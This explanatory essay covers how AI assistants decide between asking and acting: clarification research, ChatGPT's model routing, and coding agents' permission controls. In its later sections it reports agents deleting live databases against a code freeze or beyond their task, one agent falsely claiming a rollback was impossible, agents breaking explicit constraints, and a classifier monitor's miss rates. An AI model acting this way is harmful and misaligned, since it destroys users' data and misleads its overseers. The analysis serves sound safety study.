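A user can't supply every missing fact, and shouldn't have to supply those the assistant could look up. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who wants a later flight. Only the passenger can say what "later" means, but the booking system holds the ticket number and the available seats. Li and colleagues sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench by whether the missing information concerned the state of the world (89.1%) or the user (10.9%).

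Their method, PROUR, has a language model propose several interpretations of the user's goal and estimate which action should come next under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the assistant asks the user. If they lead to similar predictions but the next action is still unclear, it checks the records or the rules. The calculation splits the total uncertainty, measured as entropy, into two parts:

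entropy of the average prediction = disagreement between interpretations + average entropy within each interpretation

Suppose "later" could mean tonight or tomorrow, and each meaning points to one particular flight. The prediction for each meaning is certain, but the average of the two is split 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. All of that entropy comes from disagreement between interpretations, and it is above PROUR's threshold of 0.25, so the assistant asks the user. Now suppose both interpretations mean tonight, and the assistant doesn't know which of two flights has a free seat. The total entropy is again 0.69, but all of it lies within the interpretations, so the assistant looks up the seats. PROUR resolves disagreement about the goal first, because until then the assistant may not know which facts to look up.

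The table shows average success on τ-bench with the same underlying agent.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Clarifier from Deng and colleagues | 22.9% | 23.6 |
| PROUR, checking the world only | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| PROUR, asking the user only | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| PROUR, choosing between them | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Choosing the right source helped more than using either alone, and it shortened the tasks. The method also helped a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose success rate rose from 37.1% to 48.2%. With an untrained model writing the questions, the rate was already 46.9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training that model. Even the best of these agents failed on more than half the tasks, so a good question doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the answer well.

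### Simulated and real users

Nearly all of these results depend on language models that play the user, and their behaviour affects what an assistant learns. Deng and colleagues found that an overly helpful simulated user spoils the training. It reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, so the clarifier gets rewarded without learning to ask specific ones. They therefore used a strict simulated user that gives details only in answer to precise questions. Real people are less strict and often volunteer information the assistant hadn't asked for.

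Simulated users don't always judge answers as people would, either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read REVOIR and ReAct conversations in the role of the user and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and six of those ten conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. If people overlook wrong answers that look plausible, they won't correct them, and acting first is riskier than REVOIR's calculation suggests. The simulated user also accepted seven of the 15 answers that people rejected.

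Pranav and colleagues tested their assistant in a preregistered study with 76 people. Participants tried to recreate photographs by writing a request and answering as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Each person completed three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
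| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The benefit of training carried over from simulated to real users, who reached a better result in less time. They had to read and write more, though, because the questions and answers were longer. The gains in similarity are small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A computer model measured similarity, so the gains don't show that people liked the images more.

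The simulation also modeled patience inaccurately. Its impatient users stopped after a random number of questions, and training against them gave no clear advantage. The real participants stopped earlier with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it what mattered. A simulated user can't get bored unless a programmer has specified how, so it is a poor guide to how many questions people will tolerate.

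### OpenAI's Model Spec

Research prototypes can give every mistake a numerical score, but a company has to tell a general assistant what to do in words. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and subject to human oversight, models should serve what people value and treat their instructions as usually the clearest signal of what that is.

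This is close to the assistance game, in which a request is evidence about the goal and may not express it fully. The word "ordinarily" allows for cases where following an instruction literally would defeat its purpose. For example, a request to delete duplicate photos could also remove the only edited copies. OpenAI's reason for the change is that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. But a model can misjudge if it decides too readily that people didn't mean what they wrote.

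The game has one user, while a commercial assistant answers to several parties. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described a chain of command consisting of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on its models, and users. It also said that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and that models shouldn't pursue it autonomously. An assistant that follows this approach shouldn't replace the user's goal with one it considers better for the world.

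*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of default behaviours from an early version of the spec, including "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". Horvitz's rule is one way to make "necessary" precise. The October values also support asking, because minimising harm is a reason to ask before an action that is hard to reverse, and respect for human agency is a reason to ask about choices that people would want to make themselves. These values also allow the threshold for asking to vary between tasks, which a single number for all requests would not.

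### Confidence that can't be trusted

The threshold rule depends on an accurate probability estimate. With a loss of 9 for a wrong action and a question that lowers the value by 0.1, an assistant should act only above 99%. If it estimates a 99.5% chance of being right but is right 97% of the time, it will act, for an average value of 0.7, when asking would have given 0.9. Small errors in the estimate matter most for the most damaging actions, because those have the highest thresholds. Like a leg's rare errors, this overconfidence is hard to measure, because a tester would need about 300 cases without a mistake to be reasonably sure of 99% accuracy.

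REVOIR's weights are especially hard to interpret as probabilities. Scores of 9 and 3 out of 10 become 75% and 25%, but nothing guarantees that the first interpretation is right three times in four. The weights also add up to 1 even if the user means something that is not on the list. An assistant that listed only the two films would calculate a 100% chance of finding the answer after one question, even if the user meant a stage production.

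The approach can be useful even when its estimates are poor. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the simulated user dismiss a fifth of the requests for clarification, a possibility REVOIR didn't account for. REVOIR still gave the best answers of the methods tested when the first answer was final. Designers can also make the approach less dependent on confidence by making actions reversible, so that a wrong estimate does less harm.

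### Questions that wear people out

A question that imposes a burden of 0.1 on its own may impose more as the tenth in a row. REVOIR's formula for question answering ignores this. It gives no penalty to a message within the word budget and penalizes a longer one in proportion to the extra words, up to 1 at twice the budget. The assistant can therefore ask any number of short questions without penalty, and with the large budget it asked more than five about a single factual query. Tang and colleagues propose limiting the total burden over time, so that each question uses up part of an allowance.

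The effort of answering a question depends on more than its length. "Which of your two accounts should I charge?" is easy, while "What tone would you like?" may take some thought. A question can also arrive when the user has left the desk and expects to return to finished work. LookOut withdrew unanswered questions after a time, and it waited longer when it estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help. That works for an optional calendar service, but an assistant that has stopped halfway through a task can't simply withdraw its question.

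### Users who don't yet know what they want

The assistance game assumes that the user has a fixed goal from the start. The design of the experiments made this true. The simulated users had a written intention, and the 76 participants in the image study could look at the target photograph throughout. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that people who delegate real work may have uncertain or changing preferences, and may want the assistant to make some decisions.

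Luo and colleagues address part of this problem. They note that people often don't know enough about an unfamiliar subject to say what a good report on it should cover, so their assistant suggests options. But they derived the "deep" intentions in their training data from the scoring rules of a research benchmark. An assistant trained this way learns to ask about what the benchmark's designers considered important, which may not be what a particular reader would have come to care about.

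A question can also create the preference it appears to uncover. Someone who has never thought about the colour of a logo will probably name a colour if asked, and the assistant will treat the answer as firm evidence. Such a user may learn more from two contrasting drafts than from five questions, because it is easier to react to a draft than to describe one that doesn't exist. REVOIR can treat the reaction as a correction, but it would be updating its belief about a goal the user was only then beginning to form.

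## ChatGPT's automatic choice of model

Someone who types a question into ChatGPT usually makes the subject clear, but seldom says how much work should go into the answer. OpenAI began using software to estimate this when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, describes a router, in effect a mode classifier for conversation, that selects which of two models will answer.

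### Two models behind one name

One of the two models, gpt-5-main, was fast and answered most questions. The other, gpt-5-thinking, was a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it replies. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer would need tools, and explicit requests like "think hard about this".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented the automatic choice of model as a relief from having to choose the "right" one. The old menu did need simplifying. It had included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, o3 and o4-mini-high, and a newcomer couldn't tell from those names which one to ask about a tax return.

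The router could choose the reasoning model for an easy question and make the user wait unnecessarily, or choose the fast model for a hard question and give an answer that might be wrong. OpenAI tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The reasoning model got 55% right and the fast one 46%, so sending 100 such questions to the fast model instead of the reasoning model would lose about nine correct answers. The loss is probably larger on problems that need several steps of logic, since reasoning can't do much to recover a fact the model never learned.

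A third kind of switch happened when people reached their usage limit, and it involved no guess about the user. ChatGPT then used smaller "mini" versions of the models. The mini reasoning model got 22% of the same questions right.

The wearer of a powered leg usually feels a serious mode error within a step. A ChatGPT user who doesn't already know the answer may never notice that the weaker GPT-5 model replied, because both models write fluently.

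### Learning from users who switch

OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. A manual switch overrides the router's choice and also serves as a training label. If someone receives a quick answer and then selects the reasoning model, the router's first choice was probably wrong.

These labels come only from people who notice a problem. Suppose the router sends 100 hard questions to the fast model, 30 users realise the answer is poor, and 10 of them switch. The router gets 10 corrections, while the other 90 cases look like successes. A switch is also ambiguous, since the user may have disliked the tone or wanted a second opinion. Only paying users had the model menu at launch, so this evidence presumably came mainly from them. Measured correctness can fill some gaps, but only for questions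 with a checkable answer.

Only OpenAI has the records needed to work out how often the router chose badly, so outsiders have no equivalent of the Chicago trial's error rate.

### The first day

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on 8 August that the router had been out of service for part of its launch day, 7 August, which made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Presumably, questions that needed the reasoning model were going to the fast one. Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting which questions went to each model and would make it clearer which model was answering.

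OpenAI had removed the older models at the same time. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reported that existing chats with GPT-4o would open in GPT-5 and chats with o3 in GPT-5 Thinking, with no transition period. Fortune (2025) described users upset at losing models that had been their therapists, friends and romantic partners, and developers complaining of worse performance. Many people blamed the router.

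Users had little way of knowing whether they were right. A disappointing answer could have come from the outage, an ordinary routing mistake, or a new model whose style they disliked. Users had found GPT-5 too reserved, and on 15 August OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced a warmer default personality. Fortune reports that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Their lack of mode awareness was more basic than that of a pilot who loses track of the autopilot's mode but knows that it has modes.

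Paying users could have avoided the faulty router by selecting GPT-5 Thinking themselves. But they would have needed to know that the choice still mattered, and OpenAI had just told them that they no longer had to pick a model.

### Manual choice returns

Within a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. On 12 August it returned to the menu for all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that another setting restored GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI also let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking for GPT-5, and predicted that most would want Auto. Over the next 13 months, OpenAI gradually withdrew the automatic option from ordinary chats on its main consumer plans.

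| Date | Plans affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Free and Go, a low-cost plan | Automatic switching to reasoning ends; users select Thinking from a menu |
| 17 March 2026 | Plus and higher | Auto moves out of the main menu and becomes a setting |
| 10 June 2026 | Plus and Pro | The menu lists levels of effort; users decide whether Instant may switch to Medium |
| 6 August 2026 | Plus and Pro | One model provides both instant and slower answers, and users set the effort with a slider |
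| 14 September 2026 | Plus and Pro | Automatic switching from Instant to Thinking ends |

OpenAI said it made the December change to maximise choice. The title of Gizmodo's article, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, gives cost as the reason. Choice alone is a weak explanation, because OpenAI could have kept Auto as an option, as it did for Plus and Pro users for another nine months. Cost is plausible, since reasoning takes more computation. Speed may also have mattered. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Only OpenAI knows how many free users' questions the router had sent to the reasoning model, what they cost and whether the answers were better.

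The August 2026 change addressed one of the original complaints. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), moving to a higher effort should feel as though the same model is taking more time, without a change of tone or style. OpenAI had promised to merge the models in the system card a year earlier. The slider, like the slope setting on the Georgia Tech leg, can be slightly wrong instead of completely wrong, but somebody still has to supply the right value.

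Even a setting the user has chosen can change without their knowledge. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced the thinking time for its Extended setting while shortening the others. Until it restored the setting on 4 February, users who selected Extended knew which mode they were in but not that it gave the model less time to think.

### Routing in late 2026

In ordinary chats on Plus and Pro, the user now decides how much reasoning to request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated in October 2026 that Instant would not move to a higher level for a complex request, and that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would not change the level. Such phrases were one of the router's signals in 2025, so someone who learned to use them then may still do so and believe they are getting a slower, more careful answer.

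Free and Go users have a Think button, which gives their default model, Luna, more time to reason. Business workspaces still have a setting that lets Instant use additional reasoning automatically. On phones, paying users can hold down the send button to choose a model for a single message. This doesn't change their default, so they don't have to remember to switch back.

ChatGPT still switches models when users reach certain usage limits. The November version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* states that subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move automatically to an older model, GPT-5.6 Thinking, at medium effort. They can wait for the allowance to reset or choose another available model. The mini models that OpenAI introduced as fallbacks in April and July 2026 did not appear in the menu.

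Automatic choice also remains where users are less likely to want a menu. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Fast answers, which replies to common factual questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. It doesn't use the user's past chats or memory, and users can turn it off. If the software misclassifies a personal question as impersonal, a person with a nut allergy might get a popular recipe that contains nuts.

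A larger exception is dots, OpenAI's agents that keep working between conversations. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reported in November that dots would choose a model for each task and could combine several. Automatic choice makes more sense here than it did for chat, because someone who has handed over a week's work isn't there to move a slider for every part of it. But the choice may also serve OpenAI, since one of the added models, GPT-6.1 Terra, was faster and would help the company offer dots to more people. A user who sees only the finished work can't easily tell whether the agent picked a model because it suited the task or because it was cheap to run.

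### When a conversation turns to distress

In September 2025, OpenAI started testing a different use of the router. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. The switch was temporary and applied to individual messages. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

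Turley was responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users. They had regained their preferred model in August, and now another model was answering some of their messages. OpenAI had mentioned the plan before, but the test was already under way when he explained what users were noticing.

On 3 October, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave "signs of acute distress" as an example of what the router checked for. That phrase is much narrower than "sensitive and emotional topics", which could include a breakup, a funeral or a scene in a novel. The notes also said an updated GPT-5 Instant now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did. ChatGPT would therefore send them to Instant, which replies sooner, if the user had selected Auto or a model that doesn't reason. OpenAI based the comparison on its own evaluations, and only OpenAI can check which messages the router redirected.

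There is a good case for switching. People in a crisis are poorly able to compare language models, and some may have picked GPT-4o because it tended to agree with them. In OpenAI's offline test of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These tests covered conversations in general, so they don't show how either model responds to someone in danger. Still, a model that flatters less seems safer in a conversation about self-harm or delusions.

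The main objection is that most such switches may be mistakes. The system card described emotional dependency and distress as important but apparently uncommon, and when a condition is rare, a large share of the cases flagged can be false alarms. Suppose one message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and the router catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would redirect 900 correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so about 92% of the switches would be false alarms.

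Switching could still be worthwhile. Under the act-or-ask rule in the previous section, these numbers justify it if failing to help someone in distress does more than about 11 times as much harm as an unneeded switch. The ratio is surely far higher for a person considering suicide but may not be for someone who is merely sad, so the difference between Turley's description and the one in October matters.

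False alarms also do some harm. A person who has talked to the same model for months may suddenly get a cooler reply and think they said something wrong. A novelist may lose a character's voice halfway through a scene. Telling users about a switch when they ask is better than refusing to, but they have to suspect a switch before they can ask. Users who know that switches happen may start to wonder about every odd reply.

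OpenAI could disclose the switch by showing the model's name under every answer, which would neither delay help nor let the user refuse it. A notice only on redirected messages would be worse, because people would learn that software had judged them to be in distress, and some would reword their messages to avoid being redirected. Labeling every answer would cause less of this problem, though regular users would eventually learn which model receives redirected messages.

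When OpenAI ended the automatic choice of reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026, it said that ChatGPT could still switch models for safety reasons. OpenAI's help article repeated this in October, but the November version leaves it out. The omission doesn't show that the practice has stopped, but a subscriber who reads only the current article wouldn't learn that it had existed.

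### Overriding a switch meant to protect someone

The user should be able to overrule the router when it misjudges how hard a question is, because the router is meant to serve the user. A protective switch of model may go against what the user wants at that moment, or protect somebody else from the user, and a button that cancels the switch would also cancel the protection.

| Reason for the switch | What the software infers | What the user can do |
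|---|---|---|
| Hard question | How much reasoning the answer needs | Choose the level of effort |
| Usage limit | Nothing about the user's aim | Wait, or choose another available model |
| Emotional or sensitive topic | The user's state of mind | Ask which model is active |
| Possible user under 18 | The user's age | Check for added safeguards and verify their age |

Anthropic used another kind of protective switch in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. ChatGPT's distress routing was supposed to find a model that handled the conversation better, whereas Fable 5's safeguards protect by reducing ability, so an innocent person who triggers them gets worse help. For example, a security engineer checking her own company's server might be told that the code looks sound because the weaker model can't find the flaw.

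Disclosure is therefore more important when the replacement is weaker. If the engineer knew that a weaker model had answered, she could look for help elsewhere. Attackers can already learn which wordings trigger the safeguard by sending a request in 50 versions and comparing the answers, which weakens the argument that a notice would reveal those wordings. An honest user who asks once has no other answers to compare. An open refusal also avoids false reassurance. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 may refuse some higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests or require additional checks, and that this occasionally affects legitimate requests.

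The two kinds of switch should also affect training differently. When a user goes back to the reasoning model after a poor answer, the router should learn from that choice. When someone in distress tries to get GPT-4o back, the attempt is only weak evidence that the switch was a mistake. OpenAI used the same real-time router for both purposes, and the system card lists manual switches among the router's training signals. Unless OpenAI treats the two kinds of switch separately in training, the router could learn to stop protecting the people who object most.

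A protective switch can still allow an appeal. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether users are under 18 from account behaviour, such as the times of day when they are active. An adult misjudged as a minor can override the decision by verifying their age with a selfie, which is better evidence. A selfie can't prove that someone is not in distress, so the best available remedy for a user wrongly judged to be distressed may be the one in Turley's statement, that the switch lasts for a single message and ChatGPT decides again for the next one.

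## Coding agents: when users approve, automate and interrupt

A coding agent acts on the user's files, whereas ChatGPT's router only decides which model will reply. A programmer makes a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits code and runs commands, often taking many steps before it reports back. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. If the agent misjudges what the programmer wanted, it can destroy work. Coding agents' logs record approvals, corrections and interruptions, so researchers can study trust and overrides across far more people than have ever worn a powered prosthetic leg.

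### Before, during and after an action

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. To avoid constant prompts, users can approve a class of actions in advance, such as running the project's tests. They can also interrupt the agent while it works and undo its changes afterwards, usually with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.

Each control has its own weakness. A prompt can prevent harm because it appears before the agent acts, but only if the user reads it. A rule made in advance covers commands the user has never seen, and one that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, including delete files. Interrupting requires someone to be watching. Undo can restore only what the system saved, and it can't recall a sent email.

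Many users choose the broadest permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Approval fatigue

When Claude Code did ask, users approved 97% of its prompts. A careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading. Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them, but a plan is also more likely to need changing than a routine command.

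An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

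The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so programmers at work may be more careful. But even if programmers refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs from Claude Code and nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next.)

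Anthropic concluded that experienced users stop checking every step and instead monitor the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. But the change in approval style can't easily explain the whole rise in interruptions. If each approval style had a fixed interruption rate, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in automatic ones for the average to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval rose from 20% to 40% of sessions. This calculation is rough because it mixes shares of sessions with shares of turns, but such a large gap is hard to believe. Experienced users probably differ in other ways too. Anthropic suggests that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

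The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Someone who gave up on Claude Code after a bad mistake would not have stayed long enough to count as an experienced user.

An interruption isn't always a sign of careful monitoring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% were because users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

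Independent logs suggest that most correction happens after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects real coding sessions, in which users interrupted in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7%. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) cites a study of experienced developers, 13 observed and 99 surveyed, who overwhelmingly planned before prompting and reviewed each change. Such a developer could approve every command automatically and still check all the code.

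The decisions users keep fit this pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and attributed about 70% of planning decisions to users, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic is therefore probably right that experienced users check fewer steps, but they seem to have shifted their attention mainly to plans and finished work, and to a lesser extent to watching the agent live. Users who wait for the result lose little time when a typical turn lasts 45 seconds, but they lose more in the longest turns, which by January 2026 ran for over 45 minutes.

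Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or seek approval (11%). Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

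Claude assigned these reasons by reading the transcripts, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand. Even a perfect reading would not always show why a user let a turn run uninterrupted. The user might have trusted the agent, stepped away, or missed an error.

### Judging what the user authorised

If people approve almost everything, software might check the agent's actions better than they do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a classifier, a separate language model, decides whether to approve actions in place of the user. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans.

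The agent can read files and edit them within the project without a check. The classifier judges riskier actions, such as most shell commands and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to a bad decision. A quick first stage is instructed to block when in doubt, but still lets most actions through. A second stage reasons about the actions that the first stage flagged.

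The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised the action, a stricter test than whether it would help with the user's goal. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user might have meant only the copies on their own computer, so auto mode would block the deletion. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. The classifier is also instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not permission to start.

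Anthropic tested the system on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first stage alone would block about one harmless action in twelve. The second stage removes most of those false alarms but lets more overreach through. Because the 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

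In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A version given only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed fewer dangerous actions. But it also blocked actions users had plainly requested, because it had no evidence of what they wanted.

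Wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm, because the agent is told why and tries another way. Horvitz's rule therefore favours blocking whenever consent is doubtful. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to turn to the user. Frequent blocks could still push users back to switching off all the checks, which would be worse.

In the later experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that testers had let through, and testers stopped only six that auto mode had missed. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the test is weaker evidence about cases where the user's wishes are ambiguous.

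Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

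### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On the ninth day, he discovered it had deleted a live company database. Tom's Hardware quotes him asking whether it had done this "without permission during a code and action freeze".

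The agent ignored Lemkin's instruction. Deleting a database breaks a freeze on any sensible reading, so the agent didn't need a better guess about what he meant. A clarifying question would have helped little, because he had already given the answer. The freeze was only text for the model to read, and nothing in the software prevented the deletion.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that he believed this at first but then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

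According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, even a successful rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent. If the last checkpoint was at nine and the deletion at noon, a rollback would restore the database but lose any customer records added in between.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases protects live data even when an agent doesn't follow its instructions.

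In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer and used it to delete the company's live database at its hosting provider, Railway. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it had treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

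| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user had asked for | No changes without permission | An unrelated task |
| What went wrong | The agent ignored an instruction | The agent went beyond its task |
| Undo at the time | Rollback to a checkpoint | None by the route the agent used |
| Result | User recovered the database | Host recovered the database after an outage |
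| Main safeguard added | Separate development and live databases | 48-hour delay before any deletion is final |

Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data immediately and made the backups look unavailable. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later recovered the data, as PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

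Auto mode is meant to block agents from searching for unused passwords, but a classifier can miss this. The 48-hour delay works without anyone having to infer what the user intended. It protects equally well against a misunderstanding, a disobedient agent and a tired human, as long as someone notices the problem in time.

### Ignored instructions and vague requests

Less dramatic failures are far more common. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for cases in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. In 38% of the 16,118 cases that passed a second check, the agent had broken an explicit constraint, and in 27% it had misread the developer's intent (a case could count as both). In one misreading, an agent built an endlessly scrolling page when the developer wanted numbered pages.

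An underspecified request was a cause in only 15% of all cases, so better questions alone would not prevent most of these failures. The figure is approximate, because the model's labels for causes matched those of human experts 72% of the time and it couldn't determine a cause in 27% of cases. Developers may also complain more readily about a broken rule than about a poor guess, which they might fix themselves. From February 2025 to April 2026, the overall rate of these failures fell, but broken constraints became a larger share of them.

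Questions can still help a great deal when a request is vague. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to strip most of the detail from 500 well-described software problems. Agents then tried to solve each problem from the full description, from the short one, or from the short one with a simulated user who knew the missing details. When required to ask questions, agents solved up to 74% more problems from the short descriptions than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many this way as it did from the full descriptions.

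When asking was optional, the agents had to notice that something was missing from the task. The table shows how often they failed to ask about a vague task and how often they asked about a complete one.

| Model | Instruction about questions | Vague task, no question | Complete task, unneeded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | May ask if anything is unclear | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Asking is critical to success | 10% | 36% |
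| Claude Sonnet 4 | May ask if anything is unclear | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Sonnet 3.5 ask more often, even when a task needed no clarification. Sonnet 4 became better at telling which tasks needed clarification. Qwen 3 Coder asked only when the researchers required it to, although it was about as good at programming as Sonnet 4.

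These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The short descriptions were also vaguer than most real ones, which tend to include error messages and bits of code, and the simulated user may have been more cooperative than a busy programmer. Newer benchmarks come closer to ordinary work. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) notes that most real sessions open with a brief, incomplete or vague instruction, so its simulated user refines the goal as the work proceeds. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents that must clarify a client's incomplete requirements for new software.

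### Noticing too late

People seldom stop a mistake before it happens, according to logs, experiments and incident reports. The paid testers approved most dangerous commands, and users in the *SWE-chat* logs pushed back about ten times as often as they interrupted. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Nobody reported noticing the problem before the action began, and 16 people noticed only after the action had done damage.

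The incidents alone would be weak evidence, because a user who refuses a dangerous command has no disaster to report. The experiment counted refusals as well as approvals, so it doesn't have this problem.

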